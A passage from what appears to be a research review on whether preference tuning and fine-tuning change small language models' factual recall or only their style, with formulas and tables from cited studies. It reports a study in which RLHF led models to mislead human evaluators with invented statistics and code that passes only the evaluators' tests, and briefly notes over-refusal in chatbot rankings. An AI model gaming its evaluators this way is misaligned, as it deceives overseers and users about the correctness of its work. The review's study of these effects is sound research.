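The same difficulty affects the token counts. At the rates Lin and colleagues report for Llama 2 7B, the base model would have had a different first choice at about 45 positions in a 200-token answer, and the chat model's token would have been outside the base model's top three at about 16 of them. If all 16 are stylistic words like "However" and "Remember", chat training may not have changed any facts. If one of them is a date, chat training has changed a fact, but the percentage is the same.

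Changing a name or a digit, or adding or removing the word "not", can make a true answer false. The only difference between the right and wrong totals in the pastry example was a 6 in place of an 8. Short factual answers are even easier to make false this way, since the fact may take up only one or two tokens in a sentence of fifteen. Alignment training can therefore change a small share of tokens and still raise or lower accuracy a lot. To find out which has happened, researchers would have to compare only the tokens that state the fact, or grade the claims.

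Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from small models. Lake and colleagues used open models with 7 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues used models with 7 and 13 billion. The human comparisons in *LIMA* are the main exception. But hardly any of the evidence measures how well models recall facts from memory. The outcomes are people's preferences, token ranks, word overlap, GPT-4's ratings and maths scores. TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring recall, but it mainly tests whether a model repeats popular errors, not whether it knows obscure facts such as when a little-known university opened. Closed-book scores before and after tuning are much better evidence of how tuning affects recall.

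### Scores that keep rising with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, attack the claim that a little data is enough. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 or so examples of a single task, such as maths, programming or questions that require combining two facts. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

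$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

With $b = 5$, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so the law must fail eventually, but it held over the range they tested.

They also sorted Llama 3 8B's wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew.

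Another of their experiments shows that a judge can strongly prefer the less accurate model. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 general examples from *LIMA* and another on 1,000 maths problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the answers using the judging prompt from *LIMA*, it preferred the first copy in 84.4% of cases and the second in 0.24%. Its preferences did agree with accuracy on questions that combine two facts, but the maths result is a good reason not to treat the human comparisons in *LIMA* as a measure of correctness.

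Most of this is compatible with the weak version of the argument, because training on more maths problems may only have taught the models to produce reliably the solutions they already produced occasionally. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't use repeated sampling to check this, and they studied only SFT, leaving RLHF for later work.

Their test of new facts is more relevant to knowledge. They wrote a direct question about each of 100 news events from after March 2023, the knowledge cutoff of Llama 3 8B. The base model got 8 right. A copy trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to recall an event before answering got 32 right, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing from after the cutoff. The improvement may come from better guesses, a better format or a few later documents in the pretraining data.

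They then fine-tuned both models on the events themselves. The base model now got 65 of the direct questions right and the other copy 81. Both models had trained on these same questions, so the result mostly shows memorization, but memorizing a fact is one way of storing it. SFT can evidently add facts to a small model if the examples contain them. Knowledge therefore comes "almost entirely" from pretraining because of the data developers usually use in each stage, and this could change if they used different data.

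Raghavendra and colleagues left out the released instruct version of Llama 3 8B because it refused to answer questions about events after its cutoff, and their attempts to train it out of refusing damaged its other behaviour. A learned refusal like this changes whether the model answers, which is more than a change in style.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Part of the disagreement comes from vague terms. Zhou and colleagues didn't say how few examples count as few or how good the result has to be. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces both with numbers. It defines the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use the model:

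$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program has to include everything someone adds to the model, such as a prompt, a set of training examples or new weights, each compressed as far as possible. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it has access to a pretrained model.

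The researchers tested this on maths, English-to-French translation and instruction-following, with models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of about 545 bytes raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. In translation, a 499-byte program raised the 7B model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Programs this small contain very little information, which supports the idea that the models already had the ability.

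The definition also explains how Zhou and Raghavendra could both be right, since the number of examples needed depends on the target score. A program of a few hundred bytes may be enough for 70%, while 90% takes far more information. The 32B model reached 78.4% in maths with a 151-kilobyte program, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

The results for finished chat models are more ambiguous. The best maths score the researchers found for the pretrained SmolLM3 3B model was 58.4%, using a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. After chat training, the model reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made almost no difference. The researchers interpret this as chat training making existing abilities reachable with much shorter programs. But no program they found brought the pretrained model close to 82.8%, so chat training may also have taught it something, especially since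 the training data included practice problems for this test. A better program for the pretrained model may also exist, because the method can show that a program of a certain length is sufficient but not that it is necessary.

None of the tasks measures factual recall, but the definition suggests a test. Picking one year out of a hundred takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, so a 4,358-bit program can encode at most about 650 dates that the model doesn't already favour. Suppose a chat model gets 10,000 more founding dates right than its base model. A list of those dates would take about 66,000 bits. If a 4,358-bit program raised the base model to the same score, most of the dates must already have been in its weights, and chat training may only have made them easier to retrieve. Failing to find such a program wouldn't settle the question, because one might still exist.

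## What a preference reward pays for and what it can change

Preference tuning makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Its effect on the model's accuracy about a fact therefore depends on how often the model already gave the right answer, and on whether that answer scores higher than the wrong ones. A short formula gives the effect of any score. Experiments with human raters and automatic judges show that length, confidence and formatting affect scores a good deal.

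### How a score changes the probabilities

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi$ be the model in training. The aim is to find the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big)$$

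The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving them. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, give the solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, solve this equation for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

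$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the penalty in the second part disappears only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

For any two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same question, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If a right and a wrong answer get the same score, their ratio stays the same, however high the score is.

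Suppose a model answers the question about the small university with the right year, 1923, in 10% of samples, the wrong year, 1931, in 60%, and "I don't know" in 30%. The raters can't check either year but prefer getting one, so say $r/\beta$ is +1 for both years and −1 for abstaining. Training then multiplies the probability of each year by $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, and the probability of abstaining by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, before rescaling. A reward for truth might instead give +2 for the right year, −1 for the wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

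| | 1923 (right) | 1931 (wrong) | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| After the reward for giving a year | 13.5% | 81.0% | 5.5% |
| After the reward for truth | 58.7% | 17.5% | 23.8% |
| Starting model that rarely gives 1923 | 0.01% | 60% | 39.99% |
| After the reward for truth | 0.1% | 35.5% | 64.4% |

Rewarding the model for giving a year raises accuracy by 3.5 points, but only because the model abstains less. One in seven of the years it gives is right both before and after training, and false answers rise from 60% to 81%. Accuracy could fall if the raters also found the right year, 1923, a little less appealing, perhaps because the model tended to hedge when giving it. If the right year scored +0.5, accuracy would end at 8.6%.

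Rewarding true answers makes 1923 the most likely answer, so greedy decoding would now output it. This required no new information about the university, only a score that favoured an answer the model already gave one time in ten. When 1923 starts at a probability of 0.01%, the same reward still removes many of the false answers, but the model mostly replaces them with "I don't know".

A large enough reward could in theory make even the rare answer likely. With $r/\beta$ at about 8.7 for the right year, that answer's probability would reach 50%. Yuan and colleagues point out that no finite reward can raise the probability of an answer if the starting model gives it zero probability. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so the limit in practice is sampling. In RLHF the model learns from its own samples, so a reward can't make an answer more likely if the answer never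 turns up, and an answer with a probability of 0.01% turns up on average once in 10,000 attempts.

Real training also differs from the formula in ways that can help or hurt. The formula treats every question separately, but the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding it for giving a year on a thousand questions may make it more likely to guess on others, and rewarding it for abstaining could likewise make it abstain more on others. The reward model may also contain facts that the raters and the chat model lack. For example, the reward model in the InstructGPT work was several times the size of the smallest chat model. A reward model that had stored 1923 could in principle score it above 1931 even though no rater had checked.

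### One bit per comparison

A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it conveys at most one bit of information. Identifying one year out of a hundred takes 6.6 bits, so it requires at least seven comparisons, even if every comparison is well chosen and correct.

Rankings are somewhat more efficient for the rater, but they contain less information than the number of pairs suggests. A full ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but it conveys at most 18.5 bits because there are only 362,880 possible orders. If contractors had ranked nine answers for each of the 33,000 prompts in the InstructGPT preference data, their rankings would contain at most 610,000 bits, or about 76 kilobytes. This information would have to cover everything they wanted from the model, including tone, helpfulness and safety as well as truth.

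Raters' mistakes further reduce the information in each comparison. If a rater picks the true answer 75% of the time, each comparison provides about 0.19 bits of information about which answer is true. A rater who is guessing provides no information about truth, but may still show a clear preference for longer answers.

This limit applies to the judgements, not to the text of the answers. The distinction matters for DPO because the answers in its pairs often come from other models and can contain facts that the model in training lacks. Where a larger model wrote the chosen answer, as in many of the Olmo 3 pairs, raising its probability could teach a smaller model a little of what the larger one knows, much as SFT does. Yuan and colleagues saw something similar with writing style. DPO tended to make models less human-like, but learning from the text partly offset this when the pairs consisted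 of human-written answers that were new to the model.

### Copying the manner of a better model

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) give an early example of raters rewarding style over factual accuracy in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations with users. They used SFT with no preference tuning, so the study tests what raters notice but not the effects of RLHF. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

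The models had certainly learned the style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to be authoritative in tone, compared with 98% after training, the same as for ChatGPT itself. But scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, went down:

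| Model | Before training | After imitating ChatGPT in general | After imitating its answers to short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The drop in the third column probably overstates the loss of knowledge, because the test requires an exact match with the reference answer, and a model that has learned to chat may surround the right name with other words. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the format of the benchmarks. The gain in the last column may also be partly due to format. Still, the general imitation models impressed the crowd workers without making matching gains in these scores.

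One answer in the study shows how this can happen. When asked about the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but its answer was entirely wrong, according to Gudibande and colleagues. Someone who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to mark it down.

GPT-4's ratings stayed roughly flat as the imitation training set grew, but both the ratings and the benchmark scores rose with the size of the base model. The ratings therefore reflect ability to some extent, but they are a poor measure of how much a small model knows once it has learned to sound like a large one.

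### Wrong answers that become more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested RLHF on two models with 7 billion parameters. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Human evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other model wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to run and test.

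For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and another based on human judgements of arguments like these. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, since a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own. The table gives the rise in how often evaluators accepted the model's output, and the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct:

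| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. With the second reward model, evaluators ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

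The errors had become harder to find after RLHF, even though the evaluators put in slightly more effort. They spent an average of 558 seconds on the programs written after RLHF, compared with 540 on the earlier ones, and wrote slightly more tests. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, and some of the evidence it invented was nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. In another case, the tuned model's program passed every test the evaluator had thought of but 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version.

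These results come from reading and programming tasks, so they show unfaithfulness to a document and faulty code, not false statements from memory. Three minutes is also too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully, and raters given more time might have caught more of the errors. But a rater who gets a founding date from a chatbot, without a passage or search engine, has even less to check it against. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when wrong, so the problem seems to be the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

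### Taking style out of a ranking

Votes in Chatbot Arena also show which features people reward outside the laboratory. Visitors type in a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and pick a winner. The site, then run by a group called LMSYS, turns the votes into a ranking by giving every model a strength $s$ and fitting the strengths to the results. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group added style to the calculation:

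$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+\gamma\cdot z\big)$$

Here $z$ lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists, and $\gamma$ measures how much each difference affects the vote. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total, so a gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than one between 500 and 520. The strengths $s$ then estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same style.

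Length had a coefficient of 0.249, eight times that of lists (0.031), with headers and bold text lower still. Between evenly matched models, an advantage of one unit on the normalized length scale would give the longer answer about 56% of the votes. Some models lost many places once the calculation allowed for this:

| Model | Rank by votes alone | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
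| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The two models sold as "mini" fell furthest among these, which fits the idea that style can make up for weaker content. But neither developer has disclosed its model's size, so it's unclear whether this result applies to small models. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an Interconnects newsletter post, covers GPT-4o mini's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reports that GPT-4o mini tended to use lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. LMSYS's original style control doesn't adjust for refusals.

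Tone also matters. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later post from the same site, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. The classifier's instructions described a neutral answer as "calm, factual, straightforward". An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped once the calculation allowed for tone and emojis. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the site that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to optimize for human preference.

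LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. Longer answers may win partly because they are better, for instance when they explain their reasoning, and in that case style control wrongly treats some of their quality as style. Style control also doesn't check whether answers are true. If two answers have the same length and formatting and voters can't tell which is false, the adjustment won't help the ranking favor the true one.

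### When the judge is a model

The reward models and language-model judges that stand in for people in most preference tuning can exaggerate a mild human taste.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this with pairs of answers. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three large commercial models. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the exaggerated features correlated at −0.12 with the human choices, so people slightly disliked them, but at +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

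The training data probably explains this. In the 2,500 pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. A reward model that learns to favor lists will therefore do fairly well on the training data without assessing the content. The exponential in the formula then strengthens this preference. If a list adds 1 to $r/\beta$, training multiplies the odds of an answer with a list by 2.7, even on questions where nobody would want one.

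Vagueness was among the features on which reward models and people disagreed most. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. On factual questions, this leniency could reward a model for replacing a wrong date with an unhelpfully vague answer, which is different from admitting that it doesn't know.

These biases can be reduced, but the correction can overshoot. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labeled as worse, which cut its disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, had picked up the opposite bias and scored short wrong answers above correct ones. An older reward model in the same study did no better than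 chance at telling correct from incorrect answers of ordinary length, but it usually chose correctly when the correct answer was also the wordy one. Anyone who didn't check the lengths could mistake that for a preference for correct answers.

Length bias depends on the judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, reports that GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers more than people did, by 11.3 and 9.9 points, while Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them about 2 points less than people did, so being small evidently doesn't make a judge more partial to length. Smaller judges do seem to favour their own answers more. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often Qwen models preferred their own answers with how often a panel of three stronger models preferred those same answers. The excess was 41.7 points for the model with 0.5 billion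 parameters and 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. Some of this self-preference is also about style. After another model had rewritten all the answers in the same lively style, the excess for the base Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

### Raters who can check

People may still care whether answers are true. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people, who had first said how much they cared about various qualities. Factuality averaged 88.7 out of 100, almost level with helpfulness at 89.6. But their ratings of answers were at least as closely related to length, formatting and the language of refusals as to text measures meant to capture the qualities they had named. Still, people who cared more about a quality tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on it. This suggests that people reward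 answers that seem factual to them, though they often can't tell whether an answer is factual. The study cites earlier work in which people took assertive answers to be more factual than they were.

Careful raters can often do better. Wen and colleagues took their correct answers from groups of three to five people who had the passage and no time limit, so people could answer the same kind of question that evaluators failed on in three minutes. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, majority votes among three raters slightly favoured the plainer answers. Conditions on a public voting site are very different. *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the French government's chatbot arena, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting, and that a faster reply may seem more reliable. The position of an answer can also matter. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records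 in May 2026 that votes collected during ordinary chats favoured the model on the left, and that the site had to correct for this.

Giving raters more time isn't a complete solution, because a reward model can have weaknesses of its own even if the people it learned from were careful. In the study by Wen and colleagues, one of the two reward models for question answering had learned from judgements that people made without a time limit. Training against it still raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%.

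The effect of a preference reward on accuracy also depends on which facts the raters check. Almost anyone can spot a wrong answer about the capital of Norway, but checking when an obscure university opened may require a document that is very hard to find online. Such facts are also rare in training text, so the errors a small model is most likely to make are the ones raters are least able to notice. A preference reward may therefore favour true answers mainly on questions the model could already answer.

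The earlier example suggests how much checking it would take. Suppose a quarter of the raters look up the year and score for truth, the rest reward any year, and the reward model learns the average of their scores. The right year then gets +1.25, the wrong one +0.5 and abstaining −0.75. Accuracy rises from 10% to 23.6%, but false answers also rise, from 60% to 66.8%, because most raters still reward guessing. If half the raters check, accuracy reaches 36.4% and false answers fall to 48.8%.

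## Factual accuracy before and after ordinary preference tuning

Few developers publish closed-book scores from before and after preference tuning, so much of the evidence about its effect on accuracy comes from reading tests, exam questions and model-written biographies. Scores on these can change because the model recalls more or fewer facts, declines to answer more often, or no longer answers in the format the test requires.

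### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and published scores after SFT, after RLHF, and after RLHF with pretraining text mixed in, which is the version they called InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the untuned 175B GPT-3. The well-known fall in invented content on document tasks, from 41% to 21%, combines results from all three sizes, so it is weak evidence about the small model.

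For each model size, the table gives the share of answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, that an automatic judge rated both true and informative. The SFT column only approximates the starting point for RLHF, because the RLHF runs began from SFT models whose fine-tuning data also included some pretraining text.

| Size | Untuned GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
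| 1.3B | 19.3% | 26.7% | 52.4% | 28.5% |
| 6B | 18.6% | 25.3% | 57.4% | 46.4% |
| 175B | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

RLHF alone roughly doubled the small model's score, but mixing in pretraining text removed nearly all of that gain, possibly because ordinary web text repeats many of the misconceptions in the test. Although people liked the small InstructGPT very much, its answers were true slightly less often than those of GPT-3 at the same size (29.7% versus 31.2%) when informativeness was ignored.

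Some of the truthfulness in these results comes from abstention. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. With this prompt, the 6B model trained with RLHF alone gave true answers 92.8% of the time, but only 18.7% of its answers were both true and informative. When the prompt also contained six example questions with answers, 76.0% of its answers were true and 70.4% were both true and informative, so the same model can look evasive or helpful depending on the prompt.

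The largest InstructGPT also hedged without any such instruction. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 wrote that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model learned to hedge from contractors they had told to reward humility. InstructGPT avoided GPT-3's absurd claim, but it also failed to answer a question with a fairly obvious answer.

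RLHF also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, a cost that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". One of these benchmarks, SQuAD, asks questions about a passage and scores answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with a reference answer:

| Size | Untuned GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 52.0 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| 6B | 58.7 | 46.5 | 47.4 | 47.2 |
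| 175B | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |

The small model's score fell after SFT, then rose after RLHF. Only the largest model's score fell much further after RLHF.

Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, to a hundred times its default on the 1.3B model, and the scores still did not recover. The penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, but the model uses the same parameters for everything else. Mixing in eight examples of pretraining text for every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning worked better. With this mix and example passages in the prompt, the three InstructGPT models scored 58.3, 63.8 and 69.9, about the same as GPT-3's 58.9, 62.3 and 69.8. The loss that remained without example passages was therefore probably due to answer format.

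The alignment tax doesn't measure recall, though. Two of the affected benchmarks, SQuAD and DROP, supply the passage each question is about. The other two were translation and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. A model could lose points on all four without forgetting any facts.

### Small models lose, with an exception for trivia

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the effect of RLHF on accuracy depended on model size. They applied RLHF to Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over seven tests. Accuracy fell in the smaller models, which they call a "severe" alignment tax. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained only the question, and stayed level when it also contained examples.

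This comparison comes closer than most to isolating RLHF because the models had no SFT on human-written example answers. They were all first trained to imitate how a 52B model continued text after a prompt that encouraged helpful and honest behaviour.

In six of the seven tests, the model chooses between given answers or completes a text. In the seventh, TriviaQA, it has to produce the answer to a trivia question itself. TriviaQA was also the only test on which RLHF didn't improve the two largest models' scores. The rise in their average score is therefore poor evidence that they recalled more facts. But the TriviaQA result doesn't prove that they lost factual knowledge either, since answer format may have lowered their scores here too.

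Bai and colleagues suggest several possible explanations for the pattern besides lost ability. Listing the answer options in the prompt tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The human feedback came from conversations with 52B models, so the training data best suited models of that size. RLHF also concentrates a model's probability on fewer outputs, which can cause problems on tests with a rigid format. For example, the tuned models were less than a tenth as likely as the untuned models to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, which made a test for gender bias mostly noise.

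The tax in InstructGPT instead grew with model size. Without pretraining text mixed into RLHF training, SQuAD scores ended 6.6 points below the untuned model at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 below at 6 billion and 20.6 below at 175 billion. The two teams used different data, tests and starting models, so neither result is enough to conclude that RLHF generally harms small models and helps large ones.

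Large models may not need RLHF to make these gains. On a programming test, the 52B model improved modestly after RLHF, but the untuned model did slightly better than the tuned one when its prompt included a few code examples. This fits the weak version of the "only style" claim, that tuning makes existing abilities easier to reach.

### One small model after each stage

More recently, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the released versions of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning stage. They asked each version for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other entities from the WildHalu test, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Language models then split every answer into single claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia or search results.

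Their summary measure, FActScore, is the average share of supported claims per answer, and a refusal to answer counts as 100% supported. The counts of unsupported claims below are estimates based on the published shares.

| Test and stage | Declined, out of 500 | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, SFT | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 | 30.7% | 34.7 |
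| Biographies, DPO | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 | 45.7% | 66.3 |
| Biographies, final | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 | 51.8% | 72.4 |
| WildHalu, SFT | 7 | 6,939 | about 2,000 | 77.9% | 75.6 |
| WildHalu, DPO | 25 | 7,566 | about 2,300 | 76.6% | 76.5 |
| WildHalu, final | 29 | 7,235 | about 2,000 | 78.5% | 78.4 |

On biographies, FActScore more than doubled, mostly because the model declined to answer more often. Without the refusals, the average would be about 34 after SFT, 44 after DPO and 49 at the end of training. Even this smaller rise overstates any improvement in recall, because a model that declines to describe obscure people is scored only on the easier ones.

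The number of supported claims is more informative. The model described 191 fewer people after DPO than after SFT, but its supported claims rose from 4,638 to 5,230, so it must have made more of them about at least some of the people it still described. Its WildHalu answers suggest that this was mostly because it wrote longer answers. They grew from about 18 checked claims each to about 21, although Ettinger and colleagues had designed part of the DPO data to encourage concise answers. The proportion of supported claims in them barely changed. A longer answer gives the model more chances to mention facts it had already learned, so the increase in supported claims is weak evidence of better recall.

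The final reinforcement learning stage then reduced the number of both supported and unsupported claims. It raised the share of claims that were supported by 6 points on biographies and 2 points on WildHalu, and refusals increased slightly. Very little of that stage rewards getting facts about the world right, so the model probably became more selective about what to claim.

The refusals benefit users. Unsupported claims in the biographies fell by more than half between SFT and the final model, while the number of supported claims rose slightly. The refusals also show that preference tuning doesn't have to reward guessing. In many of the DPO pairs, the chosen answer came from a much larger model than the rejected one. If the larger model more often refused to answer questions about obscure people, training on these pairs would have made the 7B model do the same, but nobody has tested this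 explanation.

Becker and colleagues did not test the base model, so these figures don't show how SFT affected its recall. They also ran SFT on the same base model themselves, using 3,468 crowd-written conversations instead of the roughly two million examples used for the official version. On WildHalu, 77.9% of claims were supported for both versions, so the larger dataset did not make the model's claims more reliable on this test.

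### Exam scores before and after DPO

Exam questions give another view of small models around preference tuning. The usual test is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. *When Data is the Algorithm* compares an SFT version of OLMo 2 7B with copies that had gone through DPO on different datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) gives these results for five existing datasets and the best of the study's own mixtures:

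| Training after SFT | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 48.6 |
| DPO on TuluDPO | 61.1 | 56.0 |
| DPO on ORPO | 61.1 | 54.6 |
| DPO on UltraFB | 61.0 | 53.8 |
| DPO on HelpSteer | 60.6 | 50.2 |
| DPO on CodePref | 60.9 | 50.4 |
| DPO on the best new mixture | 61.9 | 58.2 |

Every copy starts from the same SFT model, so the differences between them come from DPO. MMLU scores barely change with the five existing datasets, while TruthfulQA scores rise by up to 7 points. This makes sense if DPO mainly teaches the model to avoid common misconceptions and adds little to its knowledge of subjects like law or chemistry.

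Small losses also occur. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) reports that DPO lowered a 7B model's MMLU score from 60.6 to 58.4, while its scores on school science questions and HellaSwag rose by about 4 points. But the same DPO model scored 60.9 on MMLU under a different test procedure. The test procedure therefore affected the score at least as much as DPO did, so the 2-point drop is very weak evidence of forgetting.

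Larger gains can come from better reasoning. In *EngGPT2* (2026), a stage called APO, a relative of DPO, raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, from 50.7 to 57.3, and the score on a mathematics competition from 53 to 70. Many hard exam questions need several steps of working, so a model that reasons better can answer more of them without knowing more facts.

Multiple-choice tests can miss a loss of factual recall. A model that can no longer produce the area of a lake might still pick the right figure from four options, which is much easier.

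### Base models that recall more than their chat versions

In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) tested four base models and their instruct versions on the areas of 100 places, including lakes. They were choosing a model for a shared task in which language models fill in missing facts from memory, without search or fine-tuning. They phrased each question in several ways, drew 8 to 12 samples, and accepted any number within 5% of the true area.

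For each model, they report how often the most frequent answer was right, using the phrasing that worked best for that model, and how often the right answer appeared in at least one sample. The base models only completed sentences such as "The area of X is". The instruct models completed the same sentences and also answered in the chat format.

| Model | Base, most frequent answer right | Instruct, in chat | Instruct, completing sentences | At least one right sample, base | At least one right sample, instruct |
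|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% | 47% |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% | 77% |

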